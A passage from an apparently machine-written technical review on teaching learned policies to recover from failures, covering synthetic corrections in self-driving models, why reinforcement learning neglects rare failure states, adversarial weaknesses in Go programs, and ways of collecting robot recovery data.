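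The 10% collision rate is 2 of 20 scenarios, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 32%. Some scenarios gave the car too little time to avoid the obstacle. In a third test, with a slow car ahead, the version with imitation dropout did worse than the one with half the weight on imitation. The dropout version twice tried too aggressively to get around the slow car and grazed the edge of the road.

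In open-loop evaluation on 10,000 ordinary test examples, the version trained only by imitation predicted the expert's path more accurately than the final version, although it drove far worse. The final version also drove a real car, but Bansal and colleagues did not yet consider it fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

### Limits of invented corrections

The smooth return path in ChauffeurNet is a guess about what an expert would do. A driver close to the curb and pointing 40 degrees away from the road might brake hard before steering back, but the edited path always leads to the recorded endpoint. The perturbations are likewise a guess about how the model will go wrong. Unlike DART, which fits its noise to the learner's measured errors, ChauffeurNet draws its shifts from a fixed range, so a model that tends to drift 1.5 meters sideways might get little practice at correcting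 that error.

When a program changes the car's position in a recorded drive, other road users don't respond to the change. If it moves the car towards a cyclist, the cyclist continues along the recorded path, though a real one might brake or swerve. The resulting example can teach the car to keep its distance, but it can't show how the two would avoid each other.

Some failures have little to do with the car's position. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* describes an inertia problem in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car waiting at a red light is nearly always still waiting a moment later, so a cloned policy learns to associate low speed with not accelerating. It then stops too often and has trouble starting again. This resembles the robot arm that never left its rest pose. Shifting the car sideways in the training data would not break the association. Codevilla,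 Santana and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed, which encourages it to use visual cues about how fast it should be moving.

With their data, Codevilla and colleagues found augmentation less important than earlier studies had reported. They also found that more demonstrations could worsen performance in unfamiliar surroundings, because the additional data consisted mostly of common behavior. Results varied considerably with the network's random starting weights and the order of the training examples, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences between the versions of ChauffeurNet.

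A policy may not need many synthetic corrections to drive on an empty road. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) trained a small network on about 3.3 hours of driving. The only perturbations were to the car's starting pose, which varied by up to 0.25 meters to either side, 0.5 meters forward or back, and 3 degrees in heading. The policy drove for hours without a collision and sometimes returned from large deviations. However, there was no other traffic, and the simulator gave the policy the exact position of the lane center. Kieto also did not measure recovery in controlled tests, so this is only weak evidence that cloning can produce recovery.

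### Learning from the model's own near-collisions

*A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui et al., 2026) still lists covariate shift and the scarcity of critical events among the main limitations of imitation learning. More recent methods therefore run the trained model in simulation and collect corrections where it performs poorly, as DAgger does.

In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) studied SimLingo, a model that drives from camera images in CARLA. The time to collision, an estimate of how many seconds remain before the car hits another road user, was under two seconds much more often when the model was driving than in its training data. Of the 68 failures they analyzed on a closed-loop benchmark, 53 involved a collision. The training data contained many successful trips through junctions but few examples of what to do when another vehicle was about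 to cross the car's path.

Earlier driving versions of DAgger used a program called PDM-Lite as the expert, which can read the positions of all road users directly from the simulator. Zhong and colleagues took states from just before collisions and predicted what would happen if the car followed the expert's advice from there. The car would still have collided in 43% of the states from the last second before the collision, and in 30% of those from the last two seconds. One reason is that PDM-Lite follows a fixed path and responds to danger mainly by braking. Some of the training labels were therefore actions that would not have prevented the crash.

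RoG-DAgger changes the expert and the time at which it takes over:

- If braking would not prevent a collision, the expert also considers paths up to 3 meters to the side, in steps of 0.2 meters. Inside a junction it can slow to a half or a quarter of its current speed instead of stopping.
- In some runs, the expert takes over shortly before the last moment at which it can still find a safe path. In others, it takes over after a collision or another infraction.
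- The expert may respond only to road users within the model's field of view. The developers discard states before a collision if the model could not see the other vehicle, because the label would depend on information it did not have.

This process produced about 51,000 new examples, which they mixed with the original data for further training. The table compares the retrained model with the published SimLingo model. Routes in Longest6 v2 are about ten times as long as the short routes in Bench2Drive. Fail2Drive includes scenarios with unfamiliar objects and arrangements.

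| | SimLingo | RoG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 85.07 | 90.34 |
| Bench2Drive, success rate | 67.27% | 73.51% |
| Longest6 v2, driving score | 22 | 44 |
| Longest6 v2, route completion | 70% | 88% |
| Fail2Drive, success in familiar scenarios | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Fail2Drive, success in unfamiliar scenarios | 55.0% | 66.0% |

The improvement was larger on long routes and in unfamiliar scenarios. In one such scenario, where a vehicle blocked the road completely, the retrained model slowed down and stopped, while SimLingo often kept going and hit the vehicle. The training routes didn't include that exact situation, so the retrained model seems to have learned a more general response to blocked roads.

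Zhong and colleagues started from their own version of SimLingo, which had a driving score of 86.59 and a success rate of 66.36% on Bench2Drive. Retraining added 3.75 points to the driving score and about 7 percentage points to the success rate. A more conventional form of DAgger, with PDM-Lite as the expert, reached a success rate of only 66.66%, so visiting the model's own states was not enough to improve success much.

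The modified expert had a lower success rate when driving by itself than PDM-Lite (81.81% versus 92.27%), but policies trained with it performed better. Part of that advantage may come from the takeover times, which also differed in the comparison.

The benchmarks don't separate recovery from avoidance. When Zhong and colleagues trained only on what the expert did after taking over, the Bench2Drive success rate fell from 73.51% to 68.04%, so much of the benefit came from the states leading up to a failure, where the right action can prevent it. The method's search for a safe path also still assumes that other road users won't react to the car's new path. A path that looks safe may cause another driver to react badly, and a collision that looks unavoidable might not happen if the other driver brakes.

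### Corrections in reconstructed streets

Newer simulators reconstruct real streets from recorded data and render camera views from wherever the policy drives, so developers no longer need to assume that the world is flat. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used one of these simulators, AlpaSim, to adapt openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model. The adapted model came third in a 2026 driving competition run by NVIDIA, although its final training took only about one hour on a single graphics processor.

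Successive versions of the policy drove, and a map-based program corrected their steering. The program returns the car to roughly the human driver's position in the lane, using the shortest of three periods (2, 2.5 or 3 seconds) that keeps sideways acceleration within 4 meters per second squared. This refines NVIDIA's fixed two-second correction. The program gives no target path if the car is more than 5 meters or 60 degrees off course, so there is no demonstrated recovery from the most extreme deviations. In some other states without a target, the only guidance is a penalty for passing too close to obstacles and road edges.

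The main test had 433 scenes. A scene scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road, or strayed at least 4 meters from the route. Otherwise, it scored up to 1 for progress. The original openpilot model averaged 0.377 with the team's controller. Training on human recordings, including artificially perturbed positions, raised this to 0.766, and training on the policy's own drives raised it to 0.907. The number of scenes scoring zero fell from 247 to 91 and then to an average of about 35.

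Both sources of corrections improved the score. Removing the corrections to the policy's own states from the final training lowered it by 0.117, and removing the perturbed recordings lowered it by 0.063, even though all the policy's own drives remained. Gao, Liu and colleagues suggest that perturbations cover the area around every recorded position, while the policy's drives cover only the places earlier versions reached. They did not test this explanation, but the result is a good reason to combine the two methods.

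Training longer on recordings of human driving did not have the same effect. Among related variants, the one trained this way had the lowest open-loop error but added the most zero scores caused by at-fault collisions or leaving the road. The change in its average score was too small to distinguish from chance, but choosing a model by open-loop error would still have meant choosing one with more of these serious failures.

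The corrections improved the car's steering far more than its handling of traffic. The car still caused front collisions in about 15 scenes, as many as before training on its own drives. Its main protection against them was openpilot's existing estimate of the vehicle ahead, combined with a hand-written speed rule. Without that rule, the number of scenes with front collisions rose to 76.

This is not surprising, because the corrective program never commanded the car to slow down. The other vehicles also only replayed their recorded movements, so a car that stopped correctly but started again slightly late could be hit from behind by a vehicle that would have waited in real traffic. The team tried making the car stop in exactly the same place and for the same length of time as the human had, but this brought no clear improvement.

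### Returning to the original recording

Developers can also train on a model's own mistakes without asking experts for new labels. Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026), in *Rectify, Don't Regret*, did this with models that predict a vehicle's path over the next six seconds. During training, the vehicle follows the predicted path for two seconds. The model then predicts again from wherever the vehicle ended up, and the new prediction is compared with the rest of the recorded human path. If the vehicle has drifted slightly to the right, the recorded path is to its left, so the model learns to steer back.

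Each model predicts several possible paths. Training follows the one closest to the human's and corrects only that path for the resulting errors. When Yadav and colleagues let the choice of path change partway through, predictions became less accurate because one path was corrected for errors that another path had caused.

They also prevented later errors from changing earlier predictions. Neural networks learn from gradients, which indicate how each weight should change to reduce the error. If gradients pass back through the vehicle's motion, the model can reduce a later error by changing its first prediction to make the next state easier. Models trained this way collided least when they updated their path exactly as often as in training. Blocking the gradients between updates forced the model to deal with the state it had reached, and it performed better when it later updated its path more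 often.

The benefits were largest when the model replanned every half second:

| Dataset | Collision rate, standard training | Collision rate, closed-loop training | Off-road rate, standard training | Off-road rate, closed-loop training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 3.95% | 3.08% | 5.65% | 1.86% |
| DeepScenario | 4.46% | 2.92% | 22.28% | 8.62% |
| Argoverse 2 | 2.84% | 2.35% | 16.67% | 15.07% |

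When the vehicle followed a single prediction for the full six seconds, the two types of training gave similar results. This suggests that closed-loop training mainly reduced the accumulation of errors. Errors still accumulated, since on nuScenes the improved model collided less often when it replanned every two seconds (2.38%) than when it replanned every half second (3.08%). More frequent observations also gave the model more opportunities to react badly to its own drift.

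Yadav and colleagues criticize ChauffeurNet's method because a real vehicle may be unable to reach a perturbed state. They take their own states from the model's predictions, but the recorded path may still be a poor target after a large deviation. They checked whether this caused abrupt corrections on nuScenes and found fewer violations of a limit on sudden changes in acceleration (0.10% compared with 0.44%). This is reassuring for the small deviations that occur within six seconds, but the check didn't cover recovery from a skid or a near-collision.

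Traffic was again a problem because the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements. The researchers tried to make these vehicles respond by using a model to predict their movements. But they gave the model each vehicle's recorded destination to keep the scene realistic, and the vehicles mostly repeated their original paths.

### Reinforcement learning and self-play

Reinforcement learning can work without a recorded return path, since a reward can favor any maneuver that gets the car safely back on its route. In self-play, copies of the policy drive other vehicles, which can respond to its mistakes. Gao, Liu and colleagues note that two prominent systems, GigaFlow and CaRL, use exact information from the simulator instead of camera images. Reinforcement learning with cameras in reconstructed scenes requires many simulated drives. Yadav and colleagues add that training can be unstable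 and that policies may perform worse outside the simulator.

On Bench2Drive, reinforcement learning has not clearly outperformed training on corrective data. In Zhong and colleagues' comparison, MindDrive, which learns from rewards and penalties in simulated driving, scored 78.04 with a success rate of 55.09%. That is below SimLingo's result even before SimLingo's additional training. But the two models differ, so the gap doesn't show which training method is better.

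Interactive situations are the strongest reason to keep trying reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues expected that merging into traffic might require it, with simulated drivers who respond. Gao, Liu and colleagues describe a recent approach, OPTED, that combines imitation with reinforcement learning. A teacher trained by reinforcement learning labels the states that a camera-based policy reaches. The teacher can supply corrections that no human recorded, but these will be good only in states the teacher has learned to handle.

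## Why reinforcement learning also neglects failure states

A policy trained by reinforcement learning practices in the states it reaches itself, so in states it reaches often, it largely avoids the covariate shift that harms a cloned policy. A robot that drops the cup in one of every ten training episodes (runs) gets plenty of chances to practice picking it up again. But as with DAgger, failures become rare as the policy improves, so it rarely practices recovering from them.

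### How training weights each state

Let V(π) be the expected total reward of policy π, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1. Let d(s) be the policy's state distribution, with later steps discounted in the same way. Q(s,a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Policy gradient methods change the network's weights in the direction that raises V fastest:

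$$\nabla V(\pi)\;\propto\;\sum_s d(s)\sum_a Q(s,a)\,\nabla\pi(a\mid s)$$

The inner sum measures how much the policy could gain in state s by making better actions more likely. The formula multiplies this gain by d(s), so even a severe mistake has almost no influence if the policy rarely visits the state. Miani, Parton and Romito (2021) point out in *Curious Explorer* that the policy may still have to improve in such states to become nearly optimal.

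Suppose each update uses a batch of 2,000 episodes. If the robot drops the cup in 10% of them, it gets about 200 chances per batch to practice recovering. Once the drop rate falls to 0.1%, it gets about 2. If 5% of recovery attempts succeed, a batch at the higher drop rate includes about ten successful recoveries, while about 90% of batches at the lower rate include none. If only success earns a reward, the batches without a successful recovery provide no information about which recovery attempts were better.

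The overall success rate would hardly reveal the problem. At a drop rate of 0.1%, raising the recovery rate from 5% to 55% adds only 0.05 percentage points to it, less than the typical random variation of 0.07 points between batches. A developer could restore the average weight of these episodes by making the penalty for a lost cup 100 times larger. But the batch would still contain only two of them, so the updates would be noisier without using any more information.

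This neglect is reasonable if the reward reflects how bad each failure is and failures are as rare in use as in training. It becomes a problem when either condition doesn't hold, for instance when breaking a cup and injuring a person reduce the reward by the same amount.

### Slow learning from rare transitions

Q-learning estimates Q(s,a) directly and then picks the action with the highest estimate. After each step, which yields a reward r and a next state s′, it makes the update

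$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big(r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)\big)$$

where α is the learning rate. Each update passes information back by one step. Suppose retrieving a cup takes five actions, only the last earns a reward, and all estimates start at zero. The first successful recovery changes only the estimate for the fifth action, and the estimate for the first action doesn't change until the fifth success. With one drop per 1,000 episodes, this takes about 5,000 episodes even if every attempt succeeds.

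Experience replay stores past transitions and reuses them for further updates, so it can carry the reward back through all five steps from a single stored recovery. In *Convergence Results For Q-Learning With Experience Replay*, Szlak and Shamir (2021) construct a class of tasks in which critical transitions are rare relative to the time available. They prove that ordinary Q-learning does not converge to the best policy on these tasks, but that it can if the stored experience is replayed afterwards.

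Replay still depends on what the agent has experienced, so an agent with only two recoveries in memory can rehearse only those two. Szlak and Shamir's general convergence bound assumes that the learner tries every action in every state within a fixed window of time, and the number of updates needed grows steeply with the length of that window. Too much replay can also slow learning, because the stored transitions are only a sample of what can happen.

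Ecoffet, André and colleagues (2021) tested how rarity affects two other methods in *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*. Their agent met a series of potential partners, most of whom would never cooperate, and could earn one reward per episode by choosing a good one. As willing partners became rarer, PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, did much worse, while an evolution strategy, which compares the total scores of many slightly different policies, was unaffected. However, they lengthened the episodes so that the agent could still expect about 100 willing partners in each. Nobody lengthens a robot's training this way to make up for rare faults, so the result does not show that evolution strategies would learn to handle them.

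### Forgetting how to avoid a catastrophe

A policy can also lose a skill it has learned. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studied this in deep Q-networks (DQNs), which use a neural network to estimate Q. A DQN usually trains on a buffer of recent transitions. If the buffer holds the last 5,000 episodes and the agent now fails in 1 of every 10,000, there is about a 61% chance that the buffer contains no failures. Training then continues to change the network's weights without any examples of failure to correct its estimates for dangerous states. Keeping all past experience only delays the problem, because failures become an ever smaller share of the buffer.

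One demonstration uses a game in which a player walks along a hill that rises to the right. The reward at each step is the player's height, but going too far right means falling off, so the correct policy is to turn left near the edge. A DQN quickly learned to avoid the fall, but with further training its policy collapsed into always moving right. In Cart-Pole, where the agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart, the DQN kept failing, eventually at a constant rate.

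Their remedy is a separate network, F, that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within a given number of steps. It always trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, however rare the dangerous ones have become. The DQN's target then becomes

$$r+\max_b Q(s',b)-\lambda F(s')$$

where λ sets the size of the penalty. On the hill, every agent with this penalty stopped falling within 14 episodes. In Cart-Pole, a warning five steps ahead came too late for the agent to correct its course, so Lipton and colleagues extended the range to 20. On the Atari game Asteroids, the penalty brought higher scores and fewer lost lives. On Seaquest, scores rose but the agent lost lives about as often as before.

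If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters dangerous states with probability at most ε, a perfect F lowers average reward by at most λε. With λ = 40, the value used on the hill, this guarantee means little unless ε is well below 2.5%. The penalty also teaches the agent to stay further from the edge, so it gets even less practice at recovering if something pushes it there.

### Starting states and the mismatch coefficient

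The states in which training episodes begin partly determine which other states the policy reaches. Theorists measure the effect with a mismatch coefficient. Let d*(s) be the state distribution of the best policy, π*, from the task's normal starting states, and let d(s) be that of the current policy during training. The coefficient is

$$M=\max_s\frac{d^*(s)}{d(s)}$$

This is similar to the ratio C used earlier for cloning, except that the learner's distribution is now in the denominator. If the policy can set its action probabilities separately in every state, then

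$$V(\pi^*)-V(\pi)\le M\,G$$

where G is the largest improvement that the gradient predicts for any change of policy. A small G means that training has nearly stopped making progress, but if M is large, the policy may still be far from the best one.

The current policy might carry an empty gripper to the shelf after every missed grasp. The best policy would go back for the cup, and might spend 2% of its steps reopening the gripper and reaching again. If the current policy is in those states on only 0.002% of its steps, M is at least 1,000. The bound then allows a shortfall of up to 0.1 even when the predicted gain is only 0.0001.

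Starting some episodes in those states reduces M. The first step of an episode makes up a fraction 1−γ of d(s). If γ = 0.99 and 10% of episodes start in the states where the robot reaches again, those states make up at least 0.1% of d(s). If they are treated as a single state, the ratio falls from 1,000 to at most 20.

M does not show whether the current policy can recover from rare outside faults, such as the gripper motor failure in the earlier example. The best policy encounters that failure about as rarely as the current one does, so the ratio is about 1 either way.

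Miani and colleagues offer a method for tasks that can restart only from their normal starting states. It trains exploring policies by rewarding visits to rarely seen states, then starts further training from the states those policies reach. The method improved two policy gradient methods on two difficult exploration tasks. The exploring policies could discover how to return to a missed cup, but their actions can't make a motor fail.

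### Weak positions in superhuman Go programs

Go programs show how badly a policy with excellent average results can play in positions it rarely practices. KataGo, a strong open-source program, learns by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

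The attacker was weak at ordinary Go and lost to human amateurs. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then capturing it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped sharply only one move before the capture, when it was too late to save the stones. A human expert learned the method from the game records and used it to beat KataGo and another leading program. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had previously exploited these weaknesses.

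KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same network, using a slightly different version of the attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was KataGo's practice from failure positions, which had grown to a few tenths of a percent of its games. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then looked for a new weakness. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional neural network with a vision transformer. The table gives their results, with one figure from *Beyond the Board*, an article on the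 same research.

| Defense | Attacker | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from failure positions, December 2023 network | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | Same attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Same network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from failure positions, May 2024 network | Another ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
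| Same defense | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Same defense | Same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones and needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. That rule rarely matters in normal games.

The defenses made attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against, and more search made some new attackers much less successful. But practice with one kind of ring did not prepare it well for rings of a different size or with different stones inside, although people find them all about equally easy to handle. Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because it may give a program little reason to explore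 such positions. They don't rule out a more general limitation of deep learning.

These win rates measure how badly the programs play in their weak positions, but not how often such positions would arise by chance, because the attackers were trained to find them. The experiments do not cover the stronger networks that the KataGo project released in March and April 2026.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports a related weakness in agents trained on poker variants and other small games. An adversary took away some of the agents' actions during play, much as a failed tool would. In a family of simplified poker games, the adversary was 2.2 times as effective as random removal in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as effective in one with 5,531. Further training did not restore the agents' performance.

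### Starting episodes in failure states

The most direct remedy is to start some episodes after the failure has happened. If a developer starts 10% of a 2,000-episode batch with the cup already on the floor, the policy gets 200 chances to practice recovering, no matter how rarely it now drops the cup. Seeing failures regularly should also make the policy less likely to forget how to recover. Results from KataGo suggest that a very small share of such starts can be enough to address a known failure, but that covering similar failures takes many varied examples.

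Starting training episodes from a failure state requires a simulator that the developer can set to that state. This is easy in Go, where the stones on the board and the earlier positions describe the situation completely. A simulated robot also needs the right joint speeds, contact forces and object positions, and a policy with memory needs a plausible history. On a real robot, somebody has to recreate the failure each time, for example by putting a cup on the floor.

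The share of training episodes that start in failure states also affects what the policy learns to do well. Miani and colleagues note that the best policy for one set of starting states can differ greatly from the best policy for another. A small network might become better at handling dropped cups but slower at ordinary grasps, so the developer has to decide how much speed to give up for better recovery.

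### Making rare faults more frequent

A simulator can also let episodes begin normally and raise the probability of a fault. In *FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), an agent decides which servers should run the services of people who move around, and whether to keep a backup on another server. At natural failure rates, the agent may learn that backups are not worth their storage cost. The simulator therefore raises the failure probability in state s from its true value ε to a higher value ε̂, and multiplies the reward and future value in each Q-learning update by a correction weight:

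$$w=\frac{\varepsilon}{\hat\varepsilon}\ \text{after a failure},\qquad w=\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\hat\varepsilon}\ \text{otherwise}$$

These importance weights correct the average to what it would be if failures had occurred at their true rate. Siew and colleagues set ε̂ to the share of the state's total expected cost that comes from failures, within fixed limits. Suppose a failure costs 1,000 and happens once in 1,000 steps, and a normal step costs 1. Failures then account for about half the expected cost, so ε̂ is about 0.5. The weighted cost is 0.002 × 1,000 = 2 after a failure and 1.998 × 1 = 1.998 otherwise. Both are very close to the true average of 1.999, so a few samples give a good estimate. If failures were sampled at their true rate, a single sample would have a standard deviation of about 32.

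Siew and colleagues prove that their basic algorithm converges to the best policy for the true failure rates. In simulations based on recorded data, it reduced costs during server failures compared with ordinary Q-learning. The method needs a good estimate of ε. It also assumes that failures don't depend on the agent's actions, so it suits outside faults better than failures caused by the policy's own errors.

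Oversampling failures and correcting with importance weights reduces noise but preserves the original priorities. The correction makes each sampled failure count for less, so in a neural network that shares parameters across states, the average update still favors common states. A developer who wants better recovery than average reward would justify has to leave out some of the correction or penalize failures more heavily.

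Oversampling also has to include states where a better action can still help. Lipton and colleagues drew catastrophic states more often from the DQN's memory, but the resulting agent did no better than an ordinary DQN. They concluded that the agent needed to learn about the dangerous states leading up to a catastrophe.

### Searching for failures

Both remedies assume that the developer knows which failures to simulate, and ordinary test runs are a slow way to discover rare ones.

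*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a model to choose the random events in a simulation so that failures become likely. It uses several of these models because a single one might find only one kind of failure. It then corrects the results with importance weights to estimate the true failure probability. On a control task, its estimates were more accurate than those of several other methods. The method is designed for testing, but a developer could use the failures it finds as starting states for training.

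Finding attacks in the Go experiments was also a form of search, and over the nine rounds it took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them. Each attacker tended to settle on one successful trick, leaving other weaknesses undiscovered.

### A separate recovery policy

Another option is to train two policies, so that learning to recover does not have to compete with learning the task. In *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), a task policy proposes each action and a safety critic, a separate network, estimates the risk that the action will eventually lead to a violation, such as hitting a wall:

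$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)=c+(1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big]$$

Here c is 1 if state s is a violation and 0 otherwise, and γ_risk reduces the weight of distant violations. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy trained only to reduce this risk acts instead. For example, with γ_risk = 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3, the recovery policy would take over when a violation was certain to occur in five steps.

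The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected these by steering the agent towards obstacles. In a task where the agent had to lift one block without toppling others, they instead added noise to its movements near the blocks. During later training, they recorded the task policy's proposed action even when the recovery policy had acted instead, so the task policy could learn that its dangerous proposals led to a detour. Without this relabeling, the agent rarely completed the task.

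Over the course of training, the method's ratio of completed tasks to violations was 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method's in six simulated environments. It was three times higher on a real surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, though with only three training runs per method. In the block-lifting task, initial training on 1,000 recorded transitions was enough for good performance, but skipping it made the results much worse.

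This approach can work without a simulator, but collecting the first data requires causing real violations. It also addresses only the moments before a violation. Each training episode ended as soon as a violation happened, so the recovery policy never practiced setting a toppled block upright. In most of the tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had detected the danger but the policy had failed to avert it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the robot could call a human supervisor at that point.

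## Collecting failure and recovery data for robots

Recovery examples are slow to collect on a real robot because somebody has to recreate each failure. Since 2025, several groups have tried to reduce this work by changing what people do when they take over from a policy, by filming human hands instead of robots, or by having software produce the corrections. The resulting policies recover much more often, but most tests use the same kinds of failure as the training data.

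### Why datasets keep the successes

Dropping failed runs makes sense for behavior cloning, which would otherwise copy their mistakes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Failure* that a failed run also doesn't show which actions would have worked.

*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* argues that teams should keep failed runs. It recommends recording what led up to the failure, when it began, what caused it, how the robot and the objects changed, what the robot did to recover, and whether that worked. Parts of a failed run, such as a clean reach before a bad grasp, can also be good demonstrations.

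Recoveries also take longer to record than successes. *EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how an operator has to create the failure, check that it is valid, steer the robot through the correction and reset the hardware. On four tabletop tasks, this produced 49 usable recoveries per hour, compared with 62 ordinary successes. The recovery rate is only about a fifth lower, so most of the extra work probably comes from the variety of failures. A task may have many more ways to fail than to succeed, and each kind of failure needs its own examples.

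### What a policy does after a miss

Chen and colleagues found that restarting a policy from a failed state, such as when the gripper is moving to the shelf empty, typically reproduced the failure. They did not report a success rate for the reruns.

Ge and colleagues measured how policies trained only on successes perform from failed states. After training on 50 successful robot demonstrations per task, the policies completed 37.5% of runs from normal starts but none of 80 runs from failed states. Adding 300 recordings of people doing each task successfully raised the success rate from normal starts to 45.0%, but the rate from failed states stayed at zero.

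Stronger policies recover somewhat more often. In *RoboCoEvo*, Qi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) looked for common failures in the runs of three leading policies, each on a different simulated platform. The policies recovered without help from between 18% and 35% of these failures.

### Takeovers that go back first

In RaC, the method from Hu and colleagues, an operator who takes over first returns the robot to a familiar state and then completes the current step of the task, whereas a supervisor in HG-DAgger steers the robot from the bad state towards the goal. If the gripper has closed beside the cup, the RaC operator opens it, raises the arm to where a reach normally begins, and then grasps the cup. The recording ends there, even though the cup isn't on the shelf yet, because any later steps would start from states that the person and the policy had produced together.

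A team using RaC first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. Operators then watch it run, take over when a failure seems imminent, and add their recordings to the data for the next round of training. The training method is still ordinary imitation learning.

Going back to a familiar state undoes some progress, so an expert who wanted to finish quickly would rarely demonstrate it. But it is often easier to learn than the task itself. When hanging a shirt, for example, a robot can try again from many arm positions, but only a few movements will get the collar onto the hanger. The policy also has plenty of data on what to do once the robot is back in a familiar state.

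Suppose each attempt at a grasp succeeds with probability p, and after a miss the policy gets back to a usable position with probability r. If the attempts are independent and there is no time limit, the chance of eventually succeeding is

$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)\,r}$$

If each grasp succeeds with probability p = 0.6, the overall success rate is 60% for a policy that never gets back into position after a miss, 75% for one that gets back with probability r = 0.5, and about 94% for r = 0.9. This gain requires no improvement in grasping, but it disappears if the same position leads to the same miss every time.

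Hu and colleagues tested RaC on three real tasks with a two-armed robot (hanging a shirt, sealing an airtight lid and packing a takeout box) and on a simulated assembly task. They report that RaC outperformed the previous best method with a tenth of the data and collection time. Success also increased with the number of recovery maneuvers the policy made.

The tenfold saving was measured partly against an earlier system on similar tasks, so differences between the systems may have contributed to it. The comparison with HG-DAgger-style takeovers is more informative because it isolates the effect of how people intervened. In that comparison, success rose faster with additional data when operators first moved the robot back.

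### Learning from good and bad attempts

RECAP, which the robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025, combines demonstrations and human takeovers with the policy's own runs, including failed ones. It relies on a value model V, which estimates from an observation o how well the run is going. In the version that Chen and colleagues used, the score for a block of b actions is its estimated advantage:

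$$\hat A_t=\sum_{j=t}^{t+b-1}r_j+V(o_{t+b})-V(o_t)$$

The reward r is zero until the run ends in success or failure, so for most blocks the score is the change in V. Moving an empty gripper to the shelf should leave V unchanged or lower it, while a successful second grasp should raise it. Training marks the top 30% of blocks as good and gives the policy this mark as an extra input. The policy can then learn from every block but produce good ones when it runs.

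This works only if the data contains good actions to imitate. Chen and colleagues tested RECAP without human takeovers on five tasks with a mobile robot. Two rounds of 20 runs per task raised average success from 41.3% to 61.3%. They explain that the policy mainly learned what to avoid from the failed runs, because a score doesn't show which action would have been better in a failed state. In the full method, people provide those actions when they take over, so this test probably understates what RECAP can do.

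### Corrections derived from human videos

Chen and colleagues developed a way to generate the missing actions. They trained three models on about a million samples from videos of people handling objects: a policy, a value model, and a dynamics model that predicts how a scene will change after a given action. The robot then collected about 400 practice runs by itself in three hours, which the researchers used to adapt the value and dynamics models to its body. After a failed run, a program went through the recorded states:

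1. It looked for a state from a successful run that showed similar progress and looked similar. If none was close enough, it skipped the failed state.
2. It generated several candidate blocks of actions by blending what the policy would do in the failed state with what it would do in the successful one.
3. The dynamics model predicted the result of each candidate, and the one with the highest predicted value became the correction.

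Each task began with 25 demonstrations. During the two rounds of improvement, people reset the scene and marked each run as a success or a failure, but did not demonstrate corrections. The average success rate across seven tasks on two robots rose from 40% to 81%, with 15 test runs per task. The method reached 85.3% on five tasks, compared with 61.3% for RECAP.

The researchers also tested the corrections directly by having the robot execute one corrective block from each of 30 failed states, then letting the original policy continue. The highest-ranked candidate led to success in 19 cases, the middle-ranked one in 10 and the lowest-ranked one in 1. A few seconds of better actions were often enough to return the robot to a state from which the original policy could finish. But retraining on candidates chosen at random was worse than using no corrections, with success in 52.0% of runs compared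 with 62.7%.

The method handles small mistakes best. In a sample of 37 failures, it produced training corrections for all 14 in which the gripper was only slightly off, and for 10 of the 15 with larger deviations. In the other 8, the scene had changed so much that the task was impossible, but the method still produced corrections for 3. Those corrections made up about 7% of the total and may have taught the policy to keep going when it should have stopped.

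### Showing recoveries by hand

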